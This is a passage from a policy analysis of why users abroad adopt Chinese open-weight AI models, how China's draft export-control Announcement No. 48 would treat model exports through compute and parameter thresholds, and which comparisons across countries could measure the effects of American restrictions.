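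Demand for open models is strong in America too. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models when officials in Washington were considering action against Chinese ones and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". All of them have access to closed American models, but they like open ones because they can adapt them and run them where they choose.

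Not every new user of a Chinese model has switched from an American one. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* found that overall AI use rose sharply after DeepSeek's launch in early 2025, which suggests that a good free product attracted people who had not been using AI.

However, American limits may have indirectly helped Chinese models spread. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that China can't amass hardware as the United States does, so it releases its models and lets developers around the world improve them. If so, the chip controls gave Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights, and the free weights then attracted users in countries that American rules had never restricted. This is plausible, but Meta published weights for years without any shortage of chips, so companies can have other reasons to publish them.

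The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim. Many ordinary users turn to Chinese chatbots when American companies refuse to serve them. In countries where American companies do offer service, people who choose Chinese models do so mainly because of price and freely available weights. Governments that want large quantities of chips do not yet have another supplier.

### Announcement No. 48

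All this assumes that China will go on giving its models away. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published the proposal as Announcement No. 48. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

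The draft would ban some of the AI items outright, such as technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It would require a licence for others, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It would restrict exports of the largest models, with thresholds that include 10^26 operations of training compute or 2 trillion parameters.

The two tests can give different answers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every parameter in use and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Take one with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

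6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, yet the model is well over the limit on size. Since Chinese developers are short of chips and often build in this way, the size test may catch them first. (The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights had also started at 10^26 operations. Washington abolished it five weeks after Beijing published its draft.)

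How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as its size. The commerce ministry set out the treatment of each route in questions and answers carried by 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The technology is already public, through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Covered, with a near-automatic licence |
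| Users reach it over the internet, or run a light version on a device | Outside the controls |
| The developer installs it in its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Covered, and needs an export licence |

Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold but is already public, so it should remain freely available. A successor of the same size would need a licence. The ministry says it would grant these licences more or less automatically on filing, and insists that it is not targeting any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to security and its competition with Washington.

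Customers who want independence from their supplier have the most to lose. A central bank in South-East Asia that buys a closed Chinese model for its own servers would need Beijing's permission, while a company that uses the same model over the internet would not. China would keep the arrangement in which suppliers can cut off their customers, much as American companies do. The ministry also promises easier exports for joint projects among members of WAICO, the AI organisation China founded in July, so access to some Chinese technology would depend partly on membership.

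One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price, including for transfers already under way. Registration doesn't require approval, but it gives the government a list of buyers. Open weights normally come with a licence that foreigners can use, so a new release might have to be registered, though the announcement doesn't make this clear.

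The public could comment until 15 November. No final list appears to have come out by early December, so the thresholds may still change. Registration continues until the final list takes effect.

For now China remains the main supplier of strong open models, and the draft is meant to keep it that way. But Beijing is now creating a licence for each large new release, and even if it grants these automatically this year, it can withhold them next year. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points out that Beijing could always have stopped a release and evidently didn't think DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough. CNAS (2026) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Jamestown expects a tiered system that keeps the most sensitive models in China.

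Companies may also close their models for reasons of their own. Alibaba published earlier versions of Qwen but kept Qwen-3.7 proprietary. In July it said Qwen-3.8 would be open, probably because Xi had just called for openness, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. If releases stopped, a country that relies on downloaded Chinese models would keep its copies, but a model that had been three to six months behind the best would be 15 to 18 months behind after a year. To stay up to date, the country would still depend on decisions by the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

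### A comparison that would settle it

A rough comparison is already possible in the former Soviet Union. OpenAI and Google exclude Belarus and Russia but serve Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where many people also speak Russian. Microsoft's first-quarter report gives the growth in each country's share of AI users since the first half of 2025:

| Country | OpenAI and Google offer service | Growth in share of AI users |
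|---|---|---|
| Belarus | No | 27.6% |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | 25.6% |
| Kyrgyzstan | Yes | 25.5% |
| Uzbekistan | Yes | 25.5% |
| Russia | No | 24.6% |

There is no sign here that exclusion slows the growth in users. DeepSeek is popular in Belarus and Russia, so the bans seem mainly to have changed whose AI people use. But countries with similar growth rates can have very different levels of use, and the Russian figures are among Microsoft's weakest. Much better evidence would come from a survey asking a few thousand people in each country which models they use, whether they pay, how they get access and what they have given up trying to do.

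Studying a country as its rules change would be better still. Syria is a good candidate because Washington has ended its main sanctions programme, but a year later OpenAI and Google still hadn't added Syria to their lists of supported countries. Researchers could survey people in Syria and Iraq before any such change and again afterwards. A lasting fall in Chinese models' share of use in Syria, with no fall in Iraq, would show that exclusion had been driving people to those models.

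For chips, the November 2026 rule has set up a test in Latin America. Brazil now needs licences for advanced chips and Mexico doesn't. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of new AI computing power rises from 2% to 9% in Brazil by the end of 2028, and from 2% to 5% in Mexico. The rise in Mexico shows what would probably have happened anyway, which leaves this much for the rule to explain:

(9 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 4 percentage points

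The comparison should also include Chile and Argentina, because Washington didn't choose Brazil at random and Mexico's closeness to the United States could itself keep the Chinese share there low. If Huawei still has few chips to spare in 2028, a result near zero would show only that Brazil had nobody else to buy from.
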